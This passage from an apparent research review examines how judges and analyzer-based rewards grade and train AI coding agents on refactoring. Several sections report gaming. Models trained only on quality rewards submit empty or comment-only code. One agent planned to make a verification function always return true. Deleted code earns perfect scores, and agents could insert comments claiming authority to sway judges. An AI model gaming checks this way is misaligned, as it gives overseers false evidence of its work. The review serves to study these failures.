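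To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues had a model compare each pair of responses on qualities such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how strongly each quality predicted developers' choices and judges' choices. For code completions and edits, judges gave clarity less weight than developers did. The researchers suggest that judges treat an edit mainly as a request to fulfill, while developers also see a chance to make the code more readable. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones.

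One example asks for a method that calculates, for each day, how long a stock's price has stayed at or below its current level. One completion handles the first day explicitly and starts its loop on the second. The other uses a single loop for every day. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges that answered consistently chose the more compact one. The developer's choice isn't obviously right, and many reviewers would accept either version.

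The study's main weakness as evidence about maintainability is that the developers were choosing code to use at that moment, and none had to modify it six months later. Few of the requests were refactorings. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

A judge that is right 56% of the time could still be useful in training if its mistakes were random. A majority vote of 101 independent judgments, each with a 56% chance of being right, would be correct about 89% of the time, and training averages over many thousands of judgments. But a judge's preference for long explanations doesn't average out, because training would reward them on every task and the agent would learn to write them.

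### Judges react to things other than the code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and changed only the judge's prompt. The judge saw two candidates, one known to be better, for tasks in writing code, repairing it and generating tests. The researchers tested twelve cues, one at a time, including a claim of authority, a statement that one candidate was a refined version, and distracting text.

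Many of the cues moved the judge toward the candidate they favored, which raised accuracy when that candidate was the better one and often lowered it sharply when it was the worse one. A distraction reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test generation from 77.46% to 62.51%. These tasks had right answers, so a difference in taste can't explain the drop.

In these experiments, the people running the judge supplied the cues and could leave them out, but a coding agent writes part of what the judge reads. It could add a comment saying that a function "follows the structure recommended in the architecture review", and the judge might react much as it did to a claim of authority. Zhao and colleagues also cite Moon and colleagues, who found that judges could be swayed by redundant code that didn't change what the program did. A builder can strip comments before grading, but then the judge can't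 tell whether they are accurate or useful.

Length can distort grades too. Kadam cites a study in which Singhal and colleagues trained language models on human preferences and found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward, a problem they traced to the reward models. Other researchers have found a length bias in model judges. Kadam notes that nobody has tested directly whether preference training makes code longer, and the answer isn't obvious for refactoring, where reviewers often like an edit because it removes code. An agent can more easily gain from lengthening the explanation that accompanies its edit, so a builder may prefer to hide the explanation from the judge.

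Judges can also favor responses that resemble their own. A rubric limits this bias because its items check specific facts, such as whether a function calls `clean_email`. In an open comparison, the judge could prefer the names, comments and layout it would have chosen. An agent trained on its verdicts would then learn that style, even if it clashes with the repository's conventions, and another judge from the same family would probably approve.

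Some errors come from asking a judge to be thorough. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a description of a programming problem and a solution, and asked whether the solution met the description. They used over 700 problems, each with a correct and a buggy solution. In one prompt, they asked only for yes or no. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they asked the model to explain what was wrong and fix it whenever it answered no.

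The models often rejected correct solutions, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection, and the longer prompts led to more wrong judgments. The models' explanations could describe errors that didn't exist. The programs were short and the question was about correctness, so the result may not carry over fully to refactoring. But a model asked whether anything is wrong with a design has even more room to invent faults, because almost any function could have another check or a different name.

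If a grader subtracts a point for each design problem a judge lists, a careful refactoring of a large file gives the judge more changed lines to criticize than a small rename does. The agent could protect its score by changing less or by adding checks that the code doesn't need. If the judge looked only at the changes, an unchanged file would lose no points.

Jin and Chen propose a filter that tests both the original solution and the judge's proposed fix. If the original passes and the "fixed" version fails, the judge's complaint was probably wrong. The filter works for claims about behavior, such as that `clean_email` crashes on an empty address, but not for a claim that `clean_email` belongs in another file, because both versions pass.

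### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A more realistic standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Whitfill and colleagues, cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues, found that automated benchmark scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the estimated rate at which maintainers would accept the solutions. For example, if a benchmark scored an agent at 60%, maintainers might accept about 36% of its solutions. The reported concerns included code quality and compatibility.

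The gap is of the same order as the one in SWE Atlas, where models passed the tests 15 to 40 percentage points more often than they met the mandatory criteria. In both studies, a good deal of the work that passed automated tests fell short of a human standard. But the studies used different tasks, so the similarity doesn't show that a maintainer would reject the same submissions that fail a rubric. A maintainer might merge a refactoring that leaves one unused import and ask for its removal later, even though it would get no credit under the rubric. A maintainer might also reject a change that meets all 18 criteria because the project plans to replace that part of the program.

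Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the comparison by Mittal and colleagues, the annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's in 83% of code completions but only 67% of requested edits. These figures are rough because each setting had only 30 examples. The expert ratings that Borg and colleagues analyzed showed similar disagreement. A judge that predicted one developer's choices with 95% accuracy would reflect that developer's taste and might not suit other developers' projects.

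People and model judges agree much more when the question is specific, as they did on the migration audit in SWE Refactor Bench and the criteria in SWE Atlas. But writing a more specific question means choosing more of the design in advance, so much of a rubric's reliability comes from leaving the judge less to decide.

A fairly simple experiment could test rubrics and model judges against maintainers' judgment. Researchers could take SWE Atlas submissions that passed the tests, hide which model wrote them, and ask at least two maintainers of each repository whether they would merge them. They could then compare each maintainer's decisions with the rubric results, an open model judge's ratings and the other maintainers' decisions. If maintainers regularly accepted submissions that failed the rubric, researchers could find the criteria responsible and check whether they describe better code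 or just the reference solution.

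## What happens when models are optimized against quality signals?

A score that matches expert judgments of existing code can stop matching them once a model is trained to raise it. The developers who wrote the Java files that Borg and colleagues analyzed weren't trying to raise a score, but training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not a programmer would call it an improvement.

A builder can also optimize against a quality signal without training the model. The model can revise its code in response to an analyzer's warnings, or it can write several versions and a program can keep the one that scores best. Researchers have tried all of these methods, though mostly on short new programs and seldom on refactorings.

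### Rewarding code that passes a type checker

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models with REAL, a method that combines a quality signal with unit tests. For maintainability, the quality signal comes from MyPy, a Python type checker. MyPy checks code without running it and reports missing type declarations and operations that don't fit the declared types. In one of their examples, a function that converts temperatures declares its input as text and then does arithmetic with it. MyPy reports the mismatch and the missing declaration of the return type.

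The training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The model writes a program and receives a reward, while a second network estimates how much reward to expect on that task. If the program earns more than the estimate, PPO makes the choices that produced it more likely, but limits how far the model can change in one step. For a program that runs, the reward is

$$
r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)t
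$$

Here $q$ is 1 if MyPy finds no problems and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the share of unit tests the program passes, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run gets −1. A diagram in the paper describes the two signals as averaged, which would mean $\alpha = 0.5$.

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming puzzles from a dataset they call APPS+ and tested them on another 519. The solutions are short, averaging about 150 tokens. To see what each part of the reward contributed, they also trained models with only the tests as the reward and with only MyPy. In this table, "correct" means that a program passes every test, and "clean" means that MyPy reports no problems.

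| Model size | Training reward | Correct | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion | None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
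| | Combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

After training on MyPy alone, the smallest model wrote clean code for 518 of the 519 puzzles but solved only 23, down from 102 before training. In an earlier experiment on security tasks, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for quality, and it began to submit programs that were empty or contained only comments, so the analyzer had nothing to report.

The same reward barely hurt the 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's correctness by only about three points. These larger models could already solve around half of the puzzles or more, so they could probably satisfy MyPy easily by adding types to a working solution. The smallest model had few working solutions to add types to. The collapse therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. But a quality-only reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, whatever the model's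 size, so good results from a large model after one training run are weak evidence that longer training would be safe.

The smallest model solved more puzzles when trained with the combined reward than with the tests alone. Type errors sometimes point to real bugs, and MyPy also gives a weak model something to learn from when it fails most of the tests. At 7 billion parameters, adding MyPy made no difference to correctness but raised the share of clean programs from 15% to 92%. Explicitly prompting the original 7-billion-parameter model for maintainable code raised its share of clean programs only from 15.8% to 23.1%.

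Training on tests alone can also damage qualities that the tests don't cover. In another part of the study, the models wrote database queries, and the detector looked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker type commands into an input field and have the database run them. After tests-only training, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct programs rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, while its share without a detected flaw fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. Pasting the user's input directly into a query works on ordinary inputs, so tests that use only those inputs reward it. On the APPS+ puzzles, tests-only training left the share of clean programs almost unchanged. An unrewarded quality seems to get worse only when neglecting it makes the tests easier to pass.

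### What REAL leaves open for refactoring

The 92% clean-code figure comes from MyPy, which also supplied the training reward. It shows that the model learned to pass MyPy's checks, but not that the code would be judged easier to maintain by another tool or a programmer. For example, MyPy normally accepts the uninformative type `Any`, so a model could avoid many errors by using it everywhere. Yao and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

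Using one tool for both training and testing also affects a comparison in the security part of the study. On one dataset, 7-billion-parameter models trained on the detector wrote code that passed it on 83% of tasks, compared with 47% for models trained on security tests. Some of that advantage was to be expected, since the detector was also used to measure it. But the models trained on the detector also solved more tasks, 76% against 63%, and the detector can't have inflated that result.

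Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one the training targeted.

The APPS+ tasks also require new programs, so the model never has to improve an existing design. If a programmer adds types to every parameter and return value in the earlier email functions, MyPy accepts both the version with two copies of the check and the version with the shared `clean_email`. Both versions pass the same tests and earn the same reward, so REAL's reward gives an agent no reason to remove the duplication. Accurate type declarations help maintainers, so a model that adds them has made a limited improvement. But the reward hardly depends on which code is grouped together, where it goes or what it is called.

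### Why an analyzer reward can shorten code

Kadam's review, citing REAL and one other study, says that rewards based only on an analyzer push models toward short or empty code. Deleting code is often the easiest way to remove a warning, particularly for a small model that can't reliably fix the code.

A refactoring agent can improve its quality score by deleting code, even code that someone needs. Suppose a 200-line file has 10 warnings, and an untested 40-line function accounts for 4 of them. An agent that deletes the function leaves 6 warnings in 160 lines, and all the tests still pass. Measuring warnings per line doesn't expose the problem, because the rate also falls, from 5 per 100 lines to 3.75. The deletion is a good refactoring if nothing uses the function, but if a customer's program calls it, the agent has been rewarded for breaking that program. Kadam reviewed studies of feedback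 loops, and one form of gaming they documented was deleted code that received a perfect maintainability score.

Other parts of training can have the opposite effect. Kadam also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that a bias in GRPO makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones. A model trained with GRPO on an analyzer penalty might therefore write longer or shorter code, depending on which effect is stronger. None of the code studies in the review controlled for this, so anyone using such a reward should track code length separately.

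Adding tests to the reward rules out an empty program but not every degenerate one. In one frontier training run that Kadam describes, an agent planned to get around the tests by making a verification function always return true. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers would also pass, and it would be very hard to maintain.

### Linter rewards that mainly improve correctness

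Two groups reported training with linter scores in 2026, and both evaluated the resulting programs only by whether they worked.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On hard problems, these models passed so few tests that a reward based on tests stayed near zero, and they learned little from it. The researchers therefore tried rewards that don't require running the code, including the overall score from Pylint, a Python linter. They counted a problem as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

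The model DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of HumanEval benchmark problems after training on Pylint scores, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. Training on Pylint scores was also slightly faster because the grader didn't have to run any programs. But in the same experiment, the model solved 65.2% after training with a reward that checked only whether the grader could find any code in its answer, so most of the gain on HumanEval can't be credited to Pylint's rules about good code. On the other two benchmarks, training on Pylint scores beat training on test results by less than one percentage point.

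Pylint's score counts both errors, such as undefined names, and style violations. A model that learns to define every name before using it will pass more tests, even if the training teaches it nothing about design. A linter is therefore useful when tests give too little feedback, but the experiment doesn't show that the code became easier to maintain.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, combined four signals to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples. Unit tests had a weight of 0.7, while valid syntax, the linter Ruff and a comparison of data flow had 0.1 each. The method traces each Ruff warning to the piece of text that caused it, so the model learns which part to change, whereas most methods give one reward for a whole program.

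The trained model solved 65.3% of the problems in a standard set of small Python tasks, up from 46.0%. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues didn't train a version without Ruff, so they can't say how much it contributed. Its share of the improvement may be small, because the reward weighted the tests seven times as heavily as Ruff. They also leave addressing a length bias in the rewards to future work. When a reward is a sum over pieces of text, a program's length can change the total even if its quality stays the same.

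A related project, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious findings from the security analyzer Bandit. Like a rule against unused imports, this penalty can remove recognizable faults, but it gives an agent little help in choosing between two sound designs.

### Learning to extract methods

Reinforcement learning on refactoring itself goes back at least to December 2024, when Palit and Sharma (2024), in *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning*, trained small language models to perform Extract Method on Java code. They used RefactoringMiner to find thousands of extractions that developers had made in open-source projects. A model first learned to imitate these examples and then practiced with PPO on others. The reward had three parts:

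$$
R=R_{\text{syntax}}+R_{\text{compile}}+R_{\text{detect}}
$$

Code scores 1 if its syntax is valid and −1 if it isn't. It scores another 1 if it compiles and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, it scores 1 if RefactoringMiner detects an extracted method and −1 if it doesn't. The total ranges from −2 to 3 and doesn't depend on running tests or measuring quality.

To evaluate the models, Palit and Sharma had GPT-4o write unit tests for 122 methods and checked the tests by hand. These are the results for Code-T5, the model that passed the most tests:

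| Training | Extraction detected | Compiled | Tests passed (of 122) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 66.4% | 72.1% | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 20.2% | 22.3% | 21 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 79.8% | 66 |

The number of tests passed rose by more than half even though tests weren't part of the reward, probably because many earlier failures came from code that didn't compile. After the full training, about 80% of the outputs compiled but only 54% passed their test, which shows the limit of training without a reward for passing tests.

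A meaningless extraction can earn the maximum reward of 3. If a model moves the first third of the order-processing function into a method called `part1` and the result compiles, it earns as much as it would for a well-chosen method with a clear name. The imitation stage kept the models closer to sensible choices by showing them where developers had split methods and what they had named the pieces. Palit and Sharma also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved too far from its starting point. When they skipped imitation and used only reinforcement learning, the models rarely produced a working extraction.

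Palit and Sharma left out examples longer than 512 tokens, the most that Code-T5 could handle, so these results cover only short methods. Newer agents can often complete such edits without special training. The difference between the two sources of training still matters, though, because the models learned whatever they knew about design from human examples, while from the reward they mostly learned to finish the edit without breaking the syntax.

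### Is the feedback useful, or just the extra attempts?

In a feedback loop, a model repeatedly revises its code in response to warnings about it. This usually reduces the warnings, but it uses several model calls, and several calls can help even without feedback. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the model writes $n$ versions independently and a program keeps the one that scores best. A matched-budget comparison gives both methods the same number of calls. Suppose a loop uses four calls to reduce a program's warnings from 20 to 10, while the best of four independent versions has 12. The feedback then accounts for only 2 of the 10 warnings removed.

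In October 2026, Kadam published such comparisons for ten techniques and four models. In each round, the analyzer loop showed a model up to three findings from Pylint, Bandit and a third tool. It kept a revision only if the revision had fewer findings and still passed the tests visible to the model. Best-of-$n$ filtered its versions with the same tests and ranked them by findings from the same tools. Kadam then counted maintainability issues per 1,000 lines with SonarQube and had Claude Opus 5.5 rate the code from 1 to 5. The SonarQube counts include Pylint's and Bandit's reports, so they aren't independent of the loop.

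| Model | Issues, one attempt | Issues, best of four | Issues, analyzer loop | Rating, one attempt | Rating, best of four | Rating, analyzer loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

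The loop uses its extra calls to remove warnings, while best-of-four uses them to sample more attempts. With four calls each, the loop left about half as many issues, but the judge rated its code lower on every model. The judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt on three of the four models, and lower on the fourth.

The two methods also differed little on cognitive complexity. The loop was clearly better on one model, clearly worse on another and about the same on the other two. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the loop's code clearly lower on three of the four models and clearly higher on none. Kadam and another engineer also rated samples by hand. Their average rating for the loop's code was 0.14 points below best-of-$n$, but the margin of error was about 0.26, so the human ratings don't confirm that the loop's code was worse. They suggest that halving the warnings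 made no large difference to a reader.

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding code that passed the tests and had no analyzer findings. When the same program picked the best of four versions from each model, the trained models' code had 6 to 7 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than the untrained models' code. The judge rated the 31B model's code about the same as before training (4.51 against 4.48) and the 26B model's slightly higher (4.44 against 4.27). The combined reward didn't cause a collapse here, but the clear gains were again on the measure used in training.

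The effect on correctness is less clear. The trained 31B model scored 88.3% on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, compared with 96.1% for a single attempt by the original model. The analyzer loop also lowered the original model's score by about 10 points, even though it rejected revisions that failed the visible tests. But HumanEval+ has been public for years, so a model may have seen its problems and solutions in training. None of the techniques made a clear difference on programming contests held after all four models had finished training.

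Kadam also ran the techniques on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of them in a single run and 66.2% with the analyzer loop, a drop larger than the margin of error. The other three models showed no clear change.

Best-of-$n$ also optimizes a score, and it has similar problems. As the number of versions increased, the selected code had fewer issues, but its HumanEval+ results fell on both Gemma models. Choosing from more versions makes it more likely that one of them has both an excellent score and a mistake the visible tests don't catch.

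A broader comparison further strengthens the case for matched budgets. Kadam tested 66 published techniques for improving maintainability, speed or security on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with a single attempt, 51 improved the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-$n$, only one was clearly better, about as many as chance alone would produce, and 22 were clearly worse.

These results come from a single-author preprint that nobody has yet replicated. The budgets match the number of calls but not their length, and they leave out training. Most of the tasks also involve writing new code. Still, the results make a fairly convincing case that anyone grading refactoring should compare a lower warning count with what the same model achieves over several attempts, using a measure that didn't guide the work.

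### Searching for a higher refactoring score

Two teams have optimized analyzer scores on real refactorings without training a model. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) used the Java analyzer PMD to find code smells in 450 files from 15 projects. A model received the most important smells, planned changes and rewrote the file. PMD then counted the smells again. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each removed 68% to 73% of the smells.

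The workflow used PMD both to choose the targets and to measure the result, so a large reduction was likely. Results on other measures, such as complexity and cohesion, improved, stayed the same or got worse depending on the model. Some rewritten files also lost public methods or assertions. One of the workflow's checks accepts a file that keeps at least 85% of its methods, so a class with 20 methods could lose three and still pass this check. A separate check covers public methods.

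On 150 of the files, Waseem and colleagues also told the models directly to reduce the smells. The structured workflow typically removed more smells than this direct request did, with smaller edits and fewer deleted public methods. Giving a model specific warnings and checking its work can evidently make it more careful than a general request does, even if the final smell count exaggerates the benefit.

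In their Code Health experiment on whole repositories, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave CodeScene's warnings to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent chose what to refactor and wrote characterization tests where it needed them. Each edit had to pass the tests and raise the Code Health score. 93 edits met both conditions, and 15 were rejected.

| Repository | Lines of code | Code Health before | After | Gain | Cost |
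|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arktype | 32,617 | 8.89 | 8.99 | 0.10 | $268 |
| Participle | 7,859 | 8.04 | 8.46 | 0.42 | $454 |
| ABS | 6,596 | 6.93 | 7.43 | 0.50 | $426 |
| Dateutil | 5,725 | 3.88 | 5.64 | 1.76 | $165 |
| Aiomonitor | 2,653 | 8.19 | 8.67 | 0.48 | $186 |

The five runs took almost 99 hours and 2.18 billion tokens. Three stopped because they had used up their budget, so those repositories might have improved further. Dateutil had by far the lowest starting score and gained the most, but its final score was still lower than any other repository's starting score.

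Tornhill, CodeScene's founder, has reported a much larger gain. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues' summary, his project raised a 300,000-line codebase from 5.6 to a perfect 10 in three weeks, with 2,903 commits and about $4,000 in model costs. That is roughly $13 per 1,000 lines, compared with $27 in the five-repository experiment.

The amount of editing differed even more. Tornhill's project had about one commit for every 100 lines of code, while the agent in the other experiment made one accepted edit for every 600. His project also had a playbook written for that codebase, which its developers kept improving, and specialized checks that behavior stayed the same. The $4,000 doesn't include the time people spent on these. Ebrahimi and colleagues used one general procedure for every repository because such preparation was impractical for each of their company's projects.

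Both results could therefore be accurate. A determined team can probably bring a codebase to the top of the scale, while an agent with a general procedure and a few hundred dollars makes modest progress. But Tornhill's company sells the score, and vendors are more likely to publicize successes than failures. Both results are also reported in Code Health, the score that guided the edits. Raising it to 10 shows that CodeScene detects few remaining problems. Showing how much easier the code had become to work with would require an independent measure, such as how long later changes take.

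Keeping only edits that raise the score may also rule out some good refactorings. To replace an old interface safely, a programmer often adds the new one first, moves the callers over one by one and deletes the old one last. While both interfaces exist, the code contains more duplication and may score worse. If an agent submits each step separately, the rule could reject the first step, and the agent would never reach the better design. Grading the whole sequence at the end would avoid this, but the agent would get less information about which steps helped.

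### Reinforcement learning on whole repositories

None of the experiments above used reinforcement learning to train an agent on repository refactoring with a reward for quality. REAL and the linter studies used new programs, and Palit and Sharma's work on single methods had no quality reward. RefactorForge covers repositories, but its model learned by imitating successful runs. The Code Health searches used a quality score without changing the model. Kadam calls REAL the clearest attempt to train for maintainability and security as well as correctness, but REAL's maintainability signal is a type checker applied to short puzzles.

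Cost is one likely reason for the gap. The Code Health experiment spent $1,500 on 108 attempted edits, or about $14 each. At that price, eight attempts at each of RefactorForge's 5,704 tasks would cost over $600,000 for one pass through the data. A company training its own smaller model would pay much less per attempt, but the agent would still have to explore a repository, run its tests and wait for an analysis each time.

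Companies that build frontier coding agents may already train them on quality rewards but not publish the results. Until someone reports such an experiment, predictions about how a quality reward would change a repository-level refactoring agent must rely on results from smaller tasks and from agents whose weights stayed fixed. Those results give good reason to expect the rewarded score to rise, but much less reason to expect the design to improve as much.

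## What do agents change when they choose the refactoring themselves?

An agent told to merge the two email checks only has to make the edit. If the developer instead says "tidy up the accounts code", the agent also has to notice the repeated check, decide whether it matters more than a confusing name elsewhere, and choose where the shared function should go. Most of the design judgment lies in those decisions, and benchmarks of named refactorings don't test them because the instruction already specifies the change.

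Thillen and colleagues built CodeTaste to test both abilities on the same code. Its 100 tasks come from 87 open-source repositories in six languages. Each task starts from the code just before its developers carried out a large refactoring that changed, on average, 91.5 files and 2,605 lines. The agent gets one of two instructions. The detailed instruction describes the developers' refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The short one names only a focus area in about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", so the agent has to choose the refactoring itself.

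### How CodeTaste scores a patch

The grader has to detect the developers' refactoring even if an agent uses different names or formatting, so it uses OpenGrep, a tool that searches for patterns in code syntax. In one task, developers replaced a general function for reading a web application's stored data with a separate function for each kind of data. The rule for the new code matches calls that pick out a single field, using any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`, such as `useSettingStore` or `useSystemStore`. Rules can also follow a value from one variable to another within a file.

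On average, a task has 63 rules for patterns that the refactoring should remove and 18 for patterns that it should introduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the task description and the old code, without seeing the developers' solution. A program then tested each rule on the old code and the developers' new code. It kept only the removal rules that matched just the old code and the introduction rules that matched just the new code.

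Let $r$ be the number of removal rules that no longer find anything after the agent's edit, $a$ the number of introduction rules that now find something, and $n$ the total number of rules. The alignment score is

$$
\text{alignment}=\mathbf{1}[\text{tests acceptable}]\cdot\frac{r+a}{n}
$$

In the task from gqlgen, a Go library, the developers replaced the type `interface{}` with its newer name `any` throughout the code. The task has 73 removal rules and 17 introduction rules. Given only the focus area, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied all 17 introduction rules but left the old name in a few places, which violated 6 removal rules. Its patch therefore satisfied 84 of the 90 rules, which scores 93.3% if the test results are acceptable and 0 otherwise. The original repository satisfies none of the rules, so a patch that changes nothing always scores 0.

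An agent's code can fail some tests and still be accepted. Thillen and colleagues run the test suite five times on the old code and five times on the developers' new code. The agent's code must fail no more tests than the run with the most failures and pass at least as many as the run with the fewest passes. For example, if the old code fails 2 to 4 tests per run and the developers' code fails 3 to 8, the agent's code can fail up to 8.

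This allows for flaky tests and tests that the developers' own refactoring broke. The minimum number of passes also stops an agent from deleting the tests it fails. But the grader only counts failures, and doesn't check whether they come from tests already known to be unreliable.

### The gap between executing and choosing

The table shows the average results for GPT-5.2, the best of the five models that Thillen and colleagues tested. The line counts leave out comments, documentation and configuration.

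| What GPT-5.2 received | Rules satisfied | Tests acceptable | Alignment | Lines edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detailed instructions | 89.0% | 76% | 69.6% | 1,978 |
| Focus area only | 10.6% | 87% | 7.9% | 632 |
| Focus area, with a separate planning stage | 16.4% | 87% | 15.1% | 1,672 |
| Focus area, with the best of several plans | 25.5% | 81% | 20.6% | 1,539 |

In the planning stage, the agent writes a plan and then starts afresh with instructions to carry it out. In the last row, the agent writes five plans, and a judge that has read the detailed description selects the one closest to the developers' refactoring. No real user could supply that judge, so 20.6% is an estimate of what GPT-5.2 might achieve if it were much better at choosing among its own plans.

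Planning almost doubled GPT-5.2's alignment, but editing too little was only part of the problem. With a plan, GPT-5.2 edited nearly as many lines as the developers' 1,954 but satisfied only 16.4% of the rules, so most of its additional edits were changes the developers hadn't made. Planning helped other models less. The average gain across all five was 2.2 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.7's alignment fell from 7.0% to 3.4%.

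The model that was better at carrying out instructions wasn't clearly better at choosing the same refactorings as the developers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 had about twice the alignment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69.6% against 32.1%), mainly because Sonnet's broad search-and-replace commands broke the tests more often. With only a focus area, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% and Sonnet 6.2%, a difference too small to mean much with 100 tasks. The newest model tested was MiniMax M2.7, from March 2026, so newer models may do better on both versions.

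### What the agents did instead

Thillen and colleagues compared some of the patches with the developers' changes, using a model to help read them and checking its findings by hand. The task with the focus area "Improve internal organization and naming" comes from Mockito, a Java testing library whose developers had split one large package into five smaller ones and renamed several classes. Working directly from the focus area, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet mostly corrected spelling mistakes in class names and made other small naming changes. They satisfied at most 1% of the rules.

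When the judge could choose among five plans, GPT-5.2 moved the code into all five packages, updating more than 60 files. It still made none of the developers' renames and satisfied 22.5% of the rules. So the model could propose the reorganization but didn't make it its first choice. It failed to judge which change mattered most, and more practice at editing wouldn't necessarily fix that.

In the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud services, the focus area was "Update test mocking dependencies". The developers had replaced an external library with one built into Python, which meant changing the imports in 178 test files. GPT-5.2 added a small file that redirected the old imports to the new library and left the test files unchanged. This worked, but every test still referred to the library the developers wanted to stop using. After writing a plan, GPT-5.2 did most of the actual replacement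 and satisfied 60.9% of the rules.

The score is less convincing for Bytebase, a tool for managing databases, where the focus area was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardized the names of page addresses in the browser code. Sonnet reorganized how the server handles requests, and GPT-5.2 removed an old function from the browser code. Neither satisfied any of the rules, with or without planning. But the server also has a routing system, and the instruction didn't limit Sonnet to the browser code.

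### Is the developers' choice the right answer?

Matching the developers' refactoring is some evidence of good judgment, because the developers knew the project and thought the change was worth editing dozens of files. An agent that often chooses the same refactoring when given only a few words has probably learned something about what developers value.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because most code has several problems and each problem has several reasonable solutions. In the Amazon task, Sonnet moved 144 of the 178 test files to the new library without any planning, but imported it directly instead of through the project's helper file. It satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, a score that Thillen and colleagues themselves call "a bit harsh". A maintainer might have asked for the other import style, but would hardly have considered most of the work wrong.

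Thillen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having Gemini 3.1 Pro delete introduction rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. A human expert checked 30 rules and reached the same decision as Gemini on 24. The expert considered 15 of the 30 too restrictive, and Gemini had kept 5 of those.

The removal rules partly address the objection, because a patch can satisfy them with any replacement. For example, an agent that removes the old library earns this credit whichever import style it chooses. GPT-5.2 satisfied 10.3% of these rules when it worked directly from the focus area, 17.2% with a plan and 26.7% with the best of five. Different solutions to the same problem therefore can't explain most of the gap. The agents usually worked on other problems, and the rules don't measure whether those were less important.

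CodeTaste also lacks a human baseline, and Thillen and colleagues say they can't predict how high a realistic score would be. GPT-5.2 with a plan would look fairly close to human judgment if experienced developers scored 25% when given the same few words and no knowledge of the project's later history, but it would look poor if they scored 70%.

### Could the alignment score train an agent?

Thillen and colleagues suggest that CodeTaste could serve as a preference signal, rewarding agents for refactoring decisions that resemble those of human developers. This would address a weakness of the quality rewards tried so far, which give an agent little reason to prefer a sensible boundary between functions to an arbitrary one. Each developer's choice depends partly on taste or circumstance, but over thousands of repositories, these individual differences might average out and leave the preferences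 that many developers share.

However, the score would often give the agent nothing to learn from if it were used directly as a reward. If eight attempts at the Bytebase task all work on the wrong part of the program, they all score 0. If one attempt happens to choose the browser code, training reinforces it even if the server needed more work.

An agent can also satisfy the rules without completing the refactoring. An introduction rule needs only one match in the whole repository, so an agent could satisfy it by using the new pattern once. With detailed instructions for the Bytebase task, Sonnet satisfied every rule but changed only 43 files, compared with the developers' 51. Thillen and colleagues describe that result as inflated. On average, more than three-quarters of a task's rules are removal rules, which an agent can satisfy by deleting code as long as the tests still pass.

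Every task comes from a refactoring that developers decided to carry out, and the collection process kept only commits that edited at least 45 files. An agent trained on these tasks would never be rewarded for leaving good code alone or for making one small, well-chosen edit, so it might learn to answer every vague request by reorganizing the whole repository. A better training set would include requests best answered with a two-line change or no change.

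Applying the signal to plans may be safer. A builder could have an agent write several plans for the same focus area and train it to prefer the one closest to what the developers did. The Mockito result suggests this could help, since one of GPT-5.2's five plans had the right idea. Comparing plans would also take less compute than carrying them all out. But the judge would make mistakes. When Thillen and colleagues could compare the results of two plans, the judge had picked the one whose result satisfied more rules 71% of the time.

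### Removing smells that a model planted

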